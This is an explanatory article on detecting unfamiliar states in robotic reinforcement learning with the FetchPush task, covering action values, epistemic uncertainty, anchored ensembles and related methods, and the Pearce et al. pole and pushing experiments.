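# Flagging Unfamiliar States with Learned Uncertainty in Robotic Reinforcement Learning

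## The pushing task, action values and unfamiliar states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Roboticists use it to train arms to push and grasp objects, mostly in simulation, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. Training covers a limited range of situations, and a working robot will eventually meet one outside that range. Researchers call such a situation out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection means trying to recognize these situations while the robot is running, early enough to stop the arm or call a person.

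Many agents learn to estimate how well each action will turn out in the long run, and an agent can also learn how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is small where the agent has trained and large elsewhere, it can be used to flag unfamiliar states. FetchPush, a simulated pushing task, is well suited to examining this idea because its documentation lists every input and the range of positions from which training starts.

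### The task

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced FetchPush as one of four tasks for a simulated Fetch robot arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm has to move a box to a target spot on the table in front of it. Its fingers are locked so it can't grasp the box, and it usually pushes and rolls the box instead. At each step the agent receives a reward of 0 if the box is within 5 cm of the target and −1 if it is any farther away, so the reward doesn't change as the box gets closer until it is within that distance.

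Farama Foundation's *Push*, the documentation page of the non-profit that now maintains the task, describes the agent's view of the scene as a list of 25 numbers. They give the position of the gripper, the position of the box (both in absolute coordinates and relative to the gripper), the rotation of the box, the displacement of the fingers, and various velocities. Three further numbers give the coordinates of the target. An agent that receives its goal as an input is called goal-conditioned, and it can use a single network for every target on the table. The environment also reports the box's current position separately as the "achieved goal", which repeats information in the list but matters for training, for reasons explained below.

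Each of the agent's actions consists of four numbers. Three of them each move the gripper a small distance along one axis, and the fourth would open and close the fingers, but they are locked. The simulator holds each action for 20 ticks of two milliseconds, so the agent acts 25 times a second. An episode lasts 50 steps by default, or two seconds. It continues after the box reaches the target, and the arm has to keep the box there.

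Before each episode, the simulator randomly places the box within 15 cm of the gripper's starting point along each horizontal axis, but at least 10 cm away from it overall. It picks the target from the same 30 cm square. The current version of the task, v4, fixes a bug that made the actual starting state differ from the documented one. The code examples in the documentation still load v3, so anyone who copies them gets the older starting states. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark. For example, Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, used the Fetch tasks to test a method for learning from written feedback.

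### What an action value is

The theory needs a few terms. A state is the condition of the world at one step, here the arm and the box. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with each step further into the future multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The action value, or Q-value, is the return that the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. For a goal-conditioned agent it depends on the goal g as well:

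$$Q^{\pi}(s, a, g) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ g]$$

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained agents on an earlier version of the pushing task with γ = 0.98, and that choice fixes the scale on which values live. Suppose the agent pays the penalty for n steps before the box arrives, and the box then stays put. The return is

$$-(1 + 0.98 + \dots + 0.98^{\,n-1}) = -50\,(1 - 0.98^{\,n})$$

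Five penalised steps are therefore worth about −4.8, and fifty about −31.8. If the box never arrives, the sum approaches −50. An action value of −5 means that success is roughly a fifth of a second away. The scale is also nonlinear, since going from 5 to 15 penalised steps lowers the value by about 8.3, while going from 50 to 60 lowers it by only about 3.3. The same uncertainty about timing, measured in steps, will look much smaller on the value scale when success is far off.

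An episode stops after 50 steps, so a hopeless one collects a discounted total of −31.8. But Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the discount to the last step just as to any other, as if the task went on for ever, so a well-trained network should give a hopeless state a value of −50.

### Learning the values

Q-learning finds these values without a model of the physics. It relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which the values of the best possible policy satisfy: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. In the deep version of the method a neural network computes Q. The agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory called the replay buffer, and the training procedure repeatedly draws a batch from it and nudges the network's output towards

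$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a', g)$$

The right-hand side combines the observed reward with the network's own estimate for the next state, which makes it a bootstrapped target. A slowly changing copy of the network usually supplies this estimate, because a target that changes at every update makes training unstable.

Finding the maximum value over four actions is easy, but it is hard when actions are continuous. For the pushing task, Andrychowicz and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradients, a relative of Q-learning that trains two networks. The actor selects an action, and the critic estimates its value. The critic's bootstrapped target uses the value of the actor's chosen action instead of the maximum over all actions.

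These methods alone make little progress on FetchPush. An untrained arm almost never gets the box within 5 cm of the target, so nearly every transition in the buffer has the same reward of −1. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their algorithm alone could not solve the task. Their remedy, hindsight experience replay, uses the fact that the goal affects what the agent does but not the physics. If the agent aimed for point A and the box ended up at point B, the episode still shows how to get a box to B. The procedure therefore stores each transition again, replacing the goal with a position the box reached later in the episode, and recomputes the reward. The "achieved goal" entry supplies these positions. With this change, the same algorithm solved pushing almost perfectly. Plappert and colleagues confirmed the advantage on the 2018 version, training for 4.75 million steps, or about 53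 hours of simulated arm movement.

Hindsight replay changes which goals are familiar to the agent, because the network trains on positions the box reached as well as on targets the simulator drew. Early in training, when the arm is poorly controlled, it may well knock the box outside the 30 cm square. Whether a goal is new to the agent therefore depends on the contents of the replay buffer, which can be only roughly inferred from the sampling rule in the documentation.

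### Four ways to be unfamiliar

A new box position is the simplest case. If the box starts 30 cm to the side of the gripper, twice as far as any starting position in training, several of the 25 numbers take values that the network has rarely or never received. A poor push from there can leave the box in an even less familiar position. As Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, an agent helps to produce its own future inputs, since each action changes the next state.

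A new goal can change only the three target coordinates, leaving the arm and the box in their usual positions. An unfamiliar goal won't necessarily lead to failure. A target 3 cm beyond the edge of the square is technically new, but an agent that generalises at all will probably reach it. A target 20 cm above the table is also new, and an arm with locked fingers can't hold the box there. A detector of unfamiliar goals is right to flag both, but only the second flag helps avoid a failure.

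Altered physics, such as a change in friction, is a separate and hard detection problem. If the table is waxed, the box slides further after each push, but the agent's inputs don't include the friction coefficient, and each observation of the gripper's position and the box's position and speed could have come from training. Only the step from one observation to the next has changed.

A faulty sensor changes the robot's readings but not the scene itself. The 2026 paper *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* simulates several such faults, including added noise, readings that drop out to zero, and crossed signals. On FetchPush, a dropout would be obvious. The gripper starts at about 1.34 m on the x axis, so a box whose x reading falls to zero appears to have jumped more than a metre away, while the separate reading of its position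 relative to the gripper still places it close by, a combination that no real scene produces. Crossed signals can be harder to notice, because each reading stays within its usual range and only the relationship between the readings is wrong.

Small sensor errors can make a trained policy fail. Andrychowicz and colleagues moved a policy from simulation to a physical Fetch robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials on a pick-and-place task, not a pushing task. The policy had trained on exact positions, but the camera system that located the real box made small errors. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in all five trials. Ten trials are very few, but sensor error is a plausible explanation for the early failures, and the example also shows that noise stops being unfamiliar once training includes it.

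The literature often uses coarser categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates sensory shifts, which change the observation but not the dynamics, from semantic shifts, which change the dynamics. The faulty sensor is a sensory shift, and the waxed table is a semantic one. The new box position and the new goal fit neither group well, since the sensors and the physics both work as before. A value estimate is most likely to react in these two cases, because the unfamiliar numbers go straight into the network that computes it.

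### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be unsure of an action's value for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. If the box stuck to the table on a random third of all pushes, the return of a push would vary however long the agent practised. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. An agent that has never pushed a box towards the far corner can't tell how well it would go, but would find out with some practice there. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Only epistemic uncertainty is relevant to whether a situation is unfamiliar. FetchPush has little aleatoric uncertainty, because the simulator draws the positions of box and target before the first step and the agent observes both.

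The line between the two is less firm than these definitions suggest. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard introduction to the subject, argues that neither is absolute and that a change of context can turn one into the other. For example, in a FetchPush variant where the box's weight changes from episode to episode, an agent that can't observe the weight would see the variation as chance at the start of an episode. If a scale were added to the table, the variation would become something the agent could learn about.

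*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. It describes cases in which no amount of data from the usual source helps, but one sample from elsewhere is enough. The waxed table is similar. An agent could train for another thousand hours at the standard friction and learn nothing about how far a box slides on wax, but a few pushes on the waxed surface would teach it a good deal. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore better defined as what more *relevant* experience would reduce. This matters for an alarm because an agent can have practised a great deal and still be ignorant of the state it is in.

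### Why the ordinary agent gives no warning

The critic of a standard FetchPush agent takes 32 numbers (25 for the scene, three for the goal and four for the action) and returns one number for any input. It could return −12 both for a box in the middle of the training square and for a box half a metre outside it. The output would not show that the first value was learned over millions of training steps while the second is just whatever the network's weights produce for an unfamiliar input.

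A low value does not by itself show that a state is unfamiliar. A box in a familiar but hopeless position should get a value near −50, and that estimate would be correct and well founded. Andrychowicz and colleagues clipped the training targets to the range from −50 to 0, but this does not limit the network's output, so an impossible value such as +3 would prove that something had gone wrong. However, there is no reason to expect unfamiliar inputs to produce impossible values, and a wrong value within the range cannot be identified from the value alone.

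The actor doesn't flag unfamiliar states either. It turns any input into a movement, which the arm carries out. Mittag and colleagues describe the result as silent degradation, meaning that performance drops outside the range of training and the system doesn't detect it. The physical robot in the 2017 experiment ran only the actor, because choosing actions doesn't require the critic after training. Any alarm that depends on values therefore requires running the critic and giving it readings that the actor may not have needed, such as the velocity of the box.

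Sedlmeier and colleagues suggested replacing the critic's single number with a distribution of possible action values for the same state, action and goal, and treating a large standard deviation or variance as the warning. This uses the value network directly, without a separate detector. They relied on an earlier result for regression models, including neural networks, that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. When uncertainty was high, the system they envisaged could hand control to a human supervisor. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, obtained their distribution from an ensemble of networks trained on the same task, and tested it on a discretised version of FetchPush with a goal the agent had never seen. The intuition is that the networks make similar predictions where they have data and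 different ones where they have none.

For the alarm to work, the width of the distribution must come from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance, and it must grow in new situations. The nonlinear value scale complicates this, because when the networks' predictions of the box's arrival time differ by ten steps, the distribution is much wider for a nearby target than for a distant one.

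## How an anchored ensemble turns disagreement into uncertainty

The networks in an ensemble can disagree about unfamiliar inputs because many parameter settings fit the same data. Training penalises errors only where there are data, so networks that start from different random parameters can produce different outputs elsewhere. The variance of their outputs at an input serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The method is easy to use because it needs only ordinary networks trained in the ordinary way.

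However, nothing forces the networks to disagree. If each model is a straight line fitted to the same five points by least squares, only one line fits best, and training will find it from any starting point. An ensemble of a hundred such models has zero variance everywhere, even far from the data. The workshop paper *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2018) cites a counterexample by Yarin Gal in which all the networks reach the same solution, and a remark by Ian Osband that ensembles may need a more rigorous notion of a prior. A prior is a distribution over the parameters before the data are taken into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Random starting parameters look like draws from a prior, but training can move a network so far from them that they no longer affect the result.

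### Why weight decay does not help

The usual way to give a single network a prior is weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters θ to the average squared error over N data points:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n - \hat y_n)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The parameters that minimise this loss are the most probable ones under a normal prior centred at zero. The penalty helps a single network by making its function smoother and less likely to fit noise, but in an ensemble it pulls all the networks towards the same point.

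Suppose a FetchPush agent trains only on targets at table height, and a preprocessing step shifts the height reading so that table height is zero. The weights attached to this input are multiplied by zero throughout training, so they don't affect the error. Only weight decay acts on them, and it drives them to zero in every network. If a target later appears 20 cm above the table, each network returns the same value as for a target on the table directly below, so the variance doesn't rise.

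Without weight decay, the same weights keep their random starting values, and the networks disagree about the raised target. But they can then overfit everywhere else, and the size of their disagreement depends on an initialisation scheme chosen to make training run smoothly. Pearce and colleagues fitted ensembles of ten networks to 20 noisy points from a sine curve, with one point shifted to make a mild outlier. The networks without weight decay were diverse but overfitted the data, while those with weight decay settled on nearly the same solution.

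Later papers from other fields describe the same problem. *Extraction of DVCS amplitudes off the nucleon* (2026), a particle-physics paper, rejects weight decay because it makes the uncertainty too small in regions without data. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024), a paper on mechanics simulations, finds that ordinary ensembles tend to understate uncertainty even when each network trains on a resampled version of the dataset.

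### The anchored loss

Anchoring keeps the penalty but gives each network its own centre. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, whose final version appeared in 2020, Pearce and colleagues draw a separate set of parameter values from the prior for each network j. This draw is the network's anchor, and the network minimises

$$\text{Loss}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n - \hat y_j(x_n)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_{\text{prior},i}^2}\,\big(\theta_{j,i} - \theta_{\text{anc},j,i}\big)^2$$

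Here σε² is the variance of the noise in the training targets, and σ²prior,i is the prior variance of parameter i. In the raised-target example, the weights attached to the height input now settle at their anchors. These anchors differ from network to network, so the networks' predictions disagree at a height they have never trained on.

The ratio of the two variances comes from Bayes' rule. With Gaussian noise and a normal prior, the negative logarithm of the posterior is the squared error divided by 2σε², plus each parameter's squared distance from the prior mean divided by twice its prior variance. Multiplying this by 2σε²/N and replacing the prior mean with the anchor gives the loss above. Noisier data strengthen the pull towards the anchor, and a broader prior weakens it. As N grows, the penalty shrinks relative to the average error, so a network with plenty of data can move far from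 its anchor.

The strength of the pull can vary greatly within a network. For a benchmark on Boston house prices, Pearce and colleagues used a network with 50 hidden units and a noise variance of 0.06. They set the prior variance to 10 for the first-layer biases and 1/50 for the output weights. The ratio of noise variance to prior variance is therefore 0.006 for the biases and 3 for the output weights, 500 times as large.

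Some later papers treat the strength of the pull as a directly adjustable setting, including *Extraction of DVCS amplitudes off the nucleon* and *An uncertainty-aware physics-informed neural network solution for the Black-Scholes equation* (2025). The second paper, which is about option pricing, also allows an anchor that comes from a first round of training on the data. The Bayesian argument for the method doesn't cover such an anchor because it isn't drawn from a prior.

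### From anchors to a variance

The full procedure for a regression task has five steps:

1. Choose the prior mean and variance of every parameter, the noise variance and the number of networks M.
2. Draw one anchor from the prior for each network and keep it fixed.
3. Draw the starting parameters of each network separately.
4. Train all the networks on the same data, each with its own anchored loss.
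5. At a new input, compute the mean of the M outputs and their variance:

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat y_j, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\hat y_j - \bar y)^2$$

This variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The procedure adds the noise variance σε² to it when forecasting the next observation, but an alarm for unfamiliar states should leave that term out.

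As an invented example, suppose five networks estimate the value of a push as −12, −11, −13, −12 and −12. The mean is −12 and the standard deviation is about 0.7. For a box far outside the training square, they might estimate −5, −30, −18, −41 and −11, with a mean of −21 and a standard deviation of about 14.5.

Pearce and colleagues used five to ten networks in their main experiments. That is far too few to describe a distribution over thousands of parameters, but each network can also be treated as a single draw from the distribution of outputs, which has only a few dimensions. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of networks. An ensemble of five gives only a rough estimate of the variance. If the outputs are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimate is about 71 per cent of the true value with five networks and 47 per cent with ten. Averaging over neighbouring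 states won't remove much of this error, because the same few anchors produce the error in every state.

The prior variance determines the ensemble's width far from the data, where the data have no influence, so that width is a design choice. For the ten regression benchmarks, the researchers chose prior variances from 2 to 200 for the first-layer biases. So a standard deviation of, say, 14.5 means little without knowing the prior and the same ensemble's widths on familiar inputs.

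In the 2018 workshop version, the anchor was the network's starting parameters. The 2020 paper reports that drawing the two separately improved its experimental results, but it doesn't give the size of the improvement. Separate draws may help because the starting parameters must have a scale at which training works well, while the anchors must have the scale of the prior, and a single draw can't always meet both requirements.

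### What the theory guarantees

The theory treats the prior as a multivariate normal distribution with covariance Σprior. It makes the same assumption about the likelihood, which measures how well each parameter setting explains the data and has its peak at μlike and covariance Σlike. The true posterior is then normal too, with covariance

$$\Sigma_{\text{post}} = \big(\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1} + \Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\big)^{-1}$$

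Training with an anchor finds a weighted average of the parameters that fit the data best and the anchor itself:

$$\hat\theta_j = \Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\mu_{\text{like}} + \Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\theta_{\text{anc},j}$$

The first term is the same for every network, so all the disagreement comes from the second. If the anchors have the covariance of the prior, the trained networks have the covariance

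$$\Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{post}} = \Sigma_{\text{post}} - \Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{post}}$$

(The corollary in the main text of the 2020 paper has one inverse too many, but the proof in its appendix has the formula above.) The ensemble has the correct mean, but its variances are generally too small. Pearce and colleagues also prove that a two-parameter model overstates the correlation between parameters, and their numerical examples suggest that larger models do too.

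The missing part, Σpost Σlike⁻¹ Σpost, comes from noise in the data. A different sample of noisy targets would have moved μlike, but all the networks train on the same targets and so share the same error. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows how to restore this part in a linear model. If each model's targets get fresh random noise and each model also gets a random anchor, the trained models are exact draws from the posterior. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution, with covariance Σprior + Σprior Σlike⁻¹ Σprior, also works, but it requires Σlike in advance, which is rarely available for a neural network. The 2018 workshop paper relied on this wider distribution when it claimed full Bayesian inference, and suggested finding a workable variance by cross-validation. The 2020 paper draws its anchors from the prior and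 claims only an approximation.

The simple version is exact in two cases. The first is for what the paper calls extrapolation parameters, which have no effect on the training error but can affect predictions elsewhere. Their posterior equals their prior, and the anchored ensemble reproduces it exactly. The proof for this case doesn't require a normal likelihood. The weights on the target's height in the example above are extrapolation parameters, and others can arise inside the network. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero below a threshold. If a unit stays below its threshold on all the training data, the data don't constrain the weight applied to its output, but an unfamiliar input can switch the unit on and make that weight affect the prediction. This is the best theoretical reason to expect a wide distribution in new situations.

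The second exact case is perfect correlation. If only the sum of two weights affects the training error, the data fix the sum and leave the difference completely free, so there is no partly determined quantity whose uncertainty the ensemble could understate. Pearce and colleagues give an example with two hidden units that both switch on between the same two data points. The true posterior variances of their output weights are 0.169 and 0.338, and the formula for the anchored ensemble gives 0.166 and 0.338.

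A real network doesn't have a normal likelihood over all its parameters. The 2018 paper proves that the likelihood is normal for the last layer of weights if the earlier layers are fixed and the noise is Gaussian. For the other parameters, Pearce and colleagues plotted the likelihood of randomly chosen ones in trained networks, varying one parameter at a time, and found roughly normal shapes near the solution. But such plots can't show the shape of the likelihood over thousands of parameters jointly. A network also has many separate solutions, and the researchers believe, but don't show, that many of them are interchangeable.

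A more direct test is to compare the ensemble's predictions with those of exact Bayesian inference. This is feasible on small datasets because a Bayesian network of unlimited width is equivalent to a Gaussian process, which can be solved exactly when there is little data. On the Boston data, the anchored ensemble's predictions came closer to the Gaussian process's as the researchers added networks and widened them, though a small gap remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units each. The approximation is therefore good in simple regression, at least when the networks are wide.

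### A one-parameter case

Take a single parameter with a prior variance of 2 and a likelihood variance of 1. The true posterior variance is

$$\frac{1}{1/2 + 1/1} = 0.667$$

Each trained model ends up a third of the way from the best-fitting value to its anchor. The variance across the ensemble is therefore a ninth of the anchors' variance, or 2/9 = 0.222, which matches the formula 0.667²/2. A second parameter with the same prior but no data has a true variance of 2 and the same variance in the ensemble. This parameter is three times as uncertain as the first, but the ensemble makes it look nine times as uncertain.

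If data cut the true variance by some factor, they cut the ensemble's variance by the square of that factor. The table shows how quickly the two variances diverge for a prior variance of 2. The last two columns compare the variance without data to the variance with data.

| Likelihood variance | True posterior variance | Anchored variance | True contrast | Ensemble's contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
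| No data | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.889 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.0045 | 21 | 441 |

An alarm only has to score unfamiliar cases higher than familiar ones. Exaggerating the contrast between them can help, because it makes a small ensemble less likely to get the order wrong by chance. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar case each get a variance estimated from five independent, normally distributed outputs. If the unfamiliar case's true variance is three times the familiar one's, the familiar case will still get the higher estimate about 16 per cent of the time. If it is nine times as large, this falls to about 3 per cent.

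But the ensemble doesn't always preserve the order of uncertainty when predictions depend on several parameters. Suppose one prediction equals a parameter whose true variance the data have reduced from 2 to 1. Another is a scaled-down version of a parameter the data didn't affect, and its true variance is 0.8. The first prediction is more uncertain, but the ensemble gives it a variance of 0.5 and the second a variance of 0.8. This reversal may even be useful for flagging unfamiliar states, since it ranks a prediction the data haven't informed at all above one they have partly informed.

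It does make the width unreliable as a measure of probability. In the example with a variance of 0.222, an interval that should contain the parameter 95 per cent of the time contains it only about 74 per cent of the time. With the more precise data in the last row of the table, it does so only about 33 per cent of the time. An engineer who sees a standard deviation of 2 can't assume that the value is probably within 4 of the mean, and so can't derive a sensible alarm threshold from the theory alone.

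In practice the loss of calibration may be milder, because real networks contain many parameters for which the method is exact or nearly so. On the ten regression datasets, Pearce and colleagues scored each method by how much probability it gave to the correct answers. The anchored ensemble beat Deep Ensembles, a popular earlier method, on all three datasets with almost no noise, but did worse on some of the noisier ones. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how the methods handle unfamiliar inputs. The researchers also questioned whether the benchmark measures uncertainty well. On one of the low-noise datasets, a single network with a constant variance did better than the anchored ensemble of five.

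### Other sources of disagreement

Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of outputs from a single network, which avoids training several. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. If the engineer leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network many times, the outputs vary, and their variance serves as the uncertainty estimate.

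Osband and colleagues object that the spread of dropout predictions does not necessarily shrink as data accumulates. They prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, training a network on many copies of a dataset gives the same dropout distribution as training it on one copy, while a Bayesian posterior would narrow. They admit that the case is somewhat contrived, but the weakness matters for an alarm because the distributions for familiar states need to narrow with practice. A later variant, Concrete Dropout, learns the rate from the data to reduce this problem.

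*Which Model to Trust* (Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi, 2021) compared several of these methods on six simulated control tasks. The networks predicted the next state instead of the value, and a planner used the predictions to choose actions. Concrete Dropout earned the highest reward on five tasks. The anchored ensemble of five needed about five times the computing time of a single network and wasn't substantially better. On one pendulum task its average reward was −290, against −280 for the single network and −81 for an ordinary ensemble.

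This is a poor result for anchoring, although the comparison has some weaknesses. The Concrete Dropout network was larger than the others on every task, and the anchors were the networks' starting parameters, which Pearce and colleagues had found to work less well. Arcieri and colleagues also measured reward rather than the detection of unfamiliar states, and a model can predict familiar transitions well but still be overconfident about new ones.

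Bootstrap resampling creates disagreement by giving each network different data. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied it to Q-learning to help an agent explore. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes the method as one network with several output heads, each with its own estimate of the action values and its own target network. A random mask attached to each stored transition determines which heads train on it. Changing the probability that a head trains on a given transition made little difference to performance.

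Resampling can't create differences that the data don't contain. Early in FetchPush training, almost every transition has a reward of −1, so whichever resampled version of the buffer each head trains on, the heads may all learn to predict failure everywhere, including places the box has never been. Osband and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in an environment where every reward is zero, and attribute it to the lack of a prior.

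Their remedy, randomised prior functions, adds a second network with fixed random parameters to each member of the ensemble. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network so that the sum fits the data. Near the data, the first network learns to cancel the fixed network's contribution. Elsewhere, training doesn't enforce this cancellation, so differences between the fixed networks make the members' predictions differ. In a linear model with noisy targets, this method is equivalent to anchoring.

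The equivalence doesn't hold in deep networks. Osband and colleagues tested both methods, combined with bootstrap resampling, on grids where the agent earns a reward only if it makes the correct move at every step, for up to 60 steps. Random exploration would need twice as many episodes for each additional step. Only the ensembles with fixed prior networks succeeded on the larger grids, and pulling parameters towards their starting values gave little or no benefit. The researchers suggest that a penalty on the parameters of a large network may only weakly affect its outputs, whereas a fixed network changes the outputs directly.

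The grid experiment is the strongest evidence that anchoring may be the weaker of the two methods in reinforcement learning, but it measured exploration instead of detection, and it used starting values as anchors, so it didn't test the improved version. Anchoring's proponents also report mixed results. In the 2018 workshop paper, an anchored ensemble learned to balance a pole on a cart no better than an unanchored one, although its variance stayed high in a state the agent was unlikely ever to observe. In the 2020 paper, where the pole had to be swung up first, all the ensembles performed similarly when there was little noise, and the anchored one performed best as the noise increased. Both pole tasks are far simpler than moving a box with a robot arm. The swing-up networks also predicted the next state, whereas networks that learn action values must fit targets that change during training,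 which the theory of anchoring doesn't cover.

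## What the FetchPush experiment did and showed

The FetchPush experiment repeats, on a harder task, a small pole-balancing study from a 2018 workshop paper by Pearce and colleagues. In that study, they also explain how an agent can choose actions when it has a spread of values for each one.

### Thompson sampling on a pole and cart

The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value might never find out that another was better. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. The agent then explores as often in states it has visited many times as in new ones.

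Thompson sampling makes exploration depend on uncertainty. The agent picks each action with the probability, given its experience so far, that this action is the best one. Pearce and colleagues used an anchored ensemble of ten networks, each with one hidden layer, and repeated four steps at every move:

1. Each network estimates the value of pushing left and of pushing right.
2. For each action, the agent computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the ten estimates and fits a normal distribution to them.
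3. It computes the probability that a draw from the "left" distribution is higher than a draw from the "right" one.
4. It goes left with that probability and otherwise goes right.

If the two draws are independent, the probability in step 3 is

$$p_{\text{left}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{left}} - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{left}} + \sigma^2_{\text{right}}}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

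Thompson sampling and ε-greedy exploration earned similar total rewards over 1,000 episodes, averaged over five training runs, and both agents ended up close to the best possible policy. The ε-greedy agent did worse at first, improved suddenly, and became unstable around episode 800, while the Thompson sampling agent improved more steadily. Neither anchoring nor the number of networks made much difference, though Pearce and colleagues suspected that both would matter more on a harder problem.

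The FetchPush agent draws a new value estimate at every step, whereas Bootstrapped DQN, as *Shared Learning* (2017) describes it, picks one at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Following one estimate helps with exploration because an agent that redraws at every step can go left, then right, and reach nowhere new. The choice also affects which states an alarm later flags as unfamiliar, since the way an agent explores determines which states enter the replay buffer.

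After training, the researchers plotted the distributions in three kinds of state. In a non-critical state, where the pole is balanced and neither action is clearly better, both distributions were narrow and the agent picked each action about half the time. In a critical state, where the pole is tilted so far that a wrong move soon leads to failure, the means differed clearly and the agent picked the correct action with high probability. In a rare state, which the agent would hardly ever observe, both distributions were broad and the agent again picked each action about half the time.

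Pearce and colleagues concluded that the agent learns to explore where mistakes do little harm. This is true when the pole is balanced, but in the rare state the agent acts almost at random whether or not a mistake would do serious harm. A robot that kept using Thompson sampling after training would therefore act most erratically in the least familiar situations. One variant in the study avoided this by switching to the highest-valued action after episode 400.

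### The simplified pushing task

Pearce and colleagues simplified FetchPush before training on it. They removed vertical movement and gave the agent four actions, which moved the gripper 0.4 units forward, backward, left or right. These are presumably units of the environment's action scale, which has a maximum of 1, because 0.4 metres would be more than the width of the 30 cm training square. The goal was always the same distance from the box, but its direction varied between episodes. The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the actions, so that the same choice could have different results. They left the reward unchanged.

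| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | 5 anchored networks, each with two hidden layers of 50 units |
| Length of training | 40,000 episodes |
| Discount factor | 0.98 |
| Interval between rounds of training | 100 episodes |
| Interval between updates of the target networks | 500 episodes |
| Replay buffer size | 100,000 |
| Batch size and learning rate | 100 and 0.001 |

The target networks, the slowly changing copies that supply the bootstrapped targets, therefore changed only about 80 times. If episodes had the default 50 steps, the agent trained on two million steps, less than half as many as in the benchmark by Plappert and colleagues. A buffer of 100,000 transitions would then hold only the latest 2,000 episodes, so by the end the networks would be training on the last twentieth of the run, when the agent was probably making fewer of its early mistakes.

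The final average reward was about −0.4. This must be an average per step, since −0.4 per episode would mean that the box typically reached its goal in less than one step. The box was therefore away from the goal about 40 per cent of the time, or 20 steps out of 50. That would happen if every episode succeeded after 20 steps, but also if three quarters succeeded after 10 steps and the rest never did. The paper doesn't give a success rate, so it is hard to judge how well the agent had learned to handle familiar goals.

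### The three scenes

After training, Pearce and colleagues plotted the distributions for all four actions in three scenes. In the first, the box and goal were in positions the agent had often encountered in training, and the arm needed to move left. The distributions were narrow and their means differed clearly. In the second, the box was already at the goal. The distributions were again narrow, but they overlapped and had higher means. This makes sense because the agent receives no penalty while the box stays there, and a single small move is unlikely to push it out. In the third, the goal was in a "peculiar" position the agent had never encountered, and all four distributions were broad.

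The scenes correspond to the critical, non-critical and rare states of the pole task. They show why an alarm has to treat width and overlap separately. The width of a distribution reflects how uncertain the agent is about the outcome of one action. The overlap between two distributions reflects how uncertain it is about which action is better. Distributions can overlap because they are broad or because their means are almost equal.

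The table illustrates this with invented values for two actions. The last column applies the formula for Thompson sampling.

| Scene | Mean values | Standard deviation of each | Chance of picking the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar push | −9.2 and −10.8 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Goal already reached | −0.3 and −0.4 | 0.3 | 59% |
| Goal never met | −18 and −20 | 8 | 57% |
| New scene where one move pushes the box off the table | −15 and −45 | 8 | over 99% |

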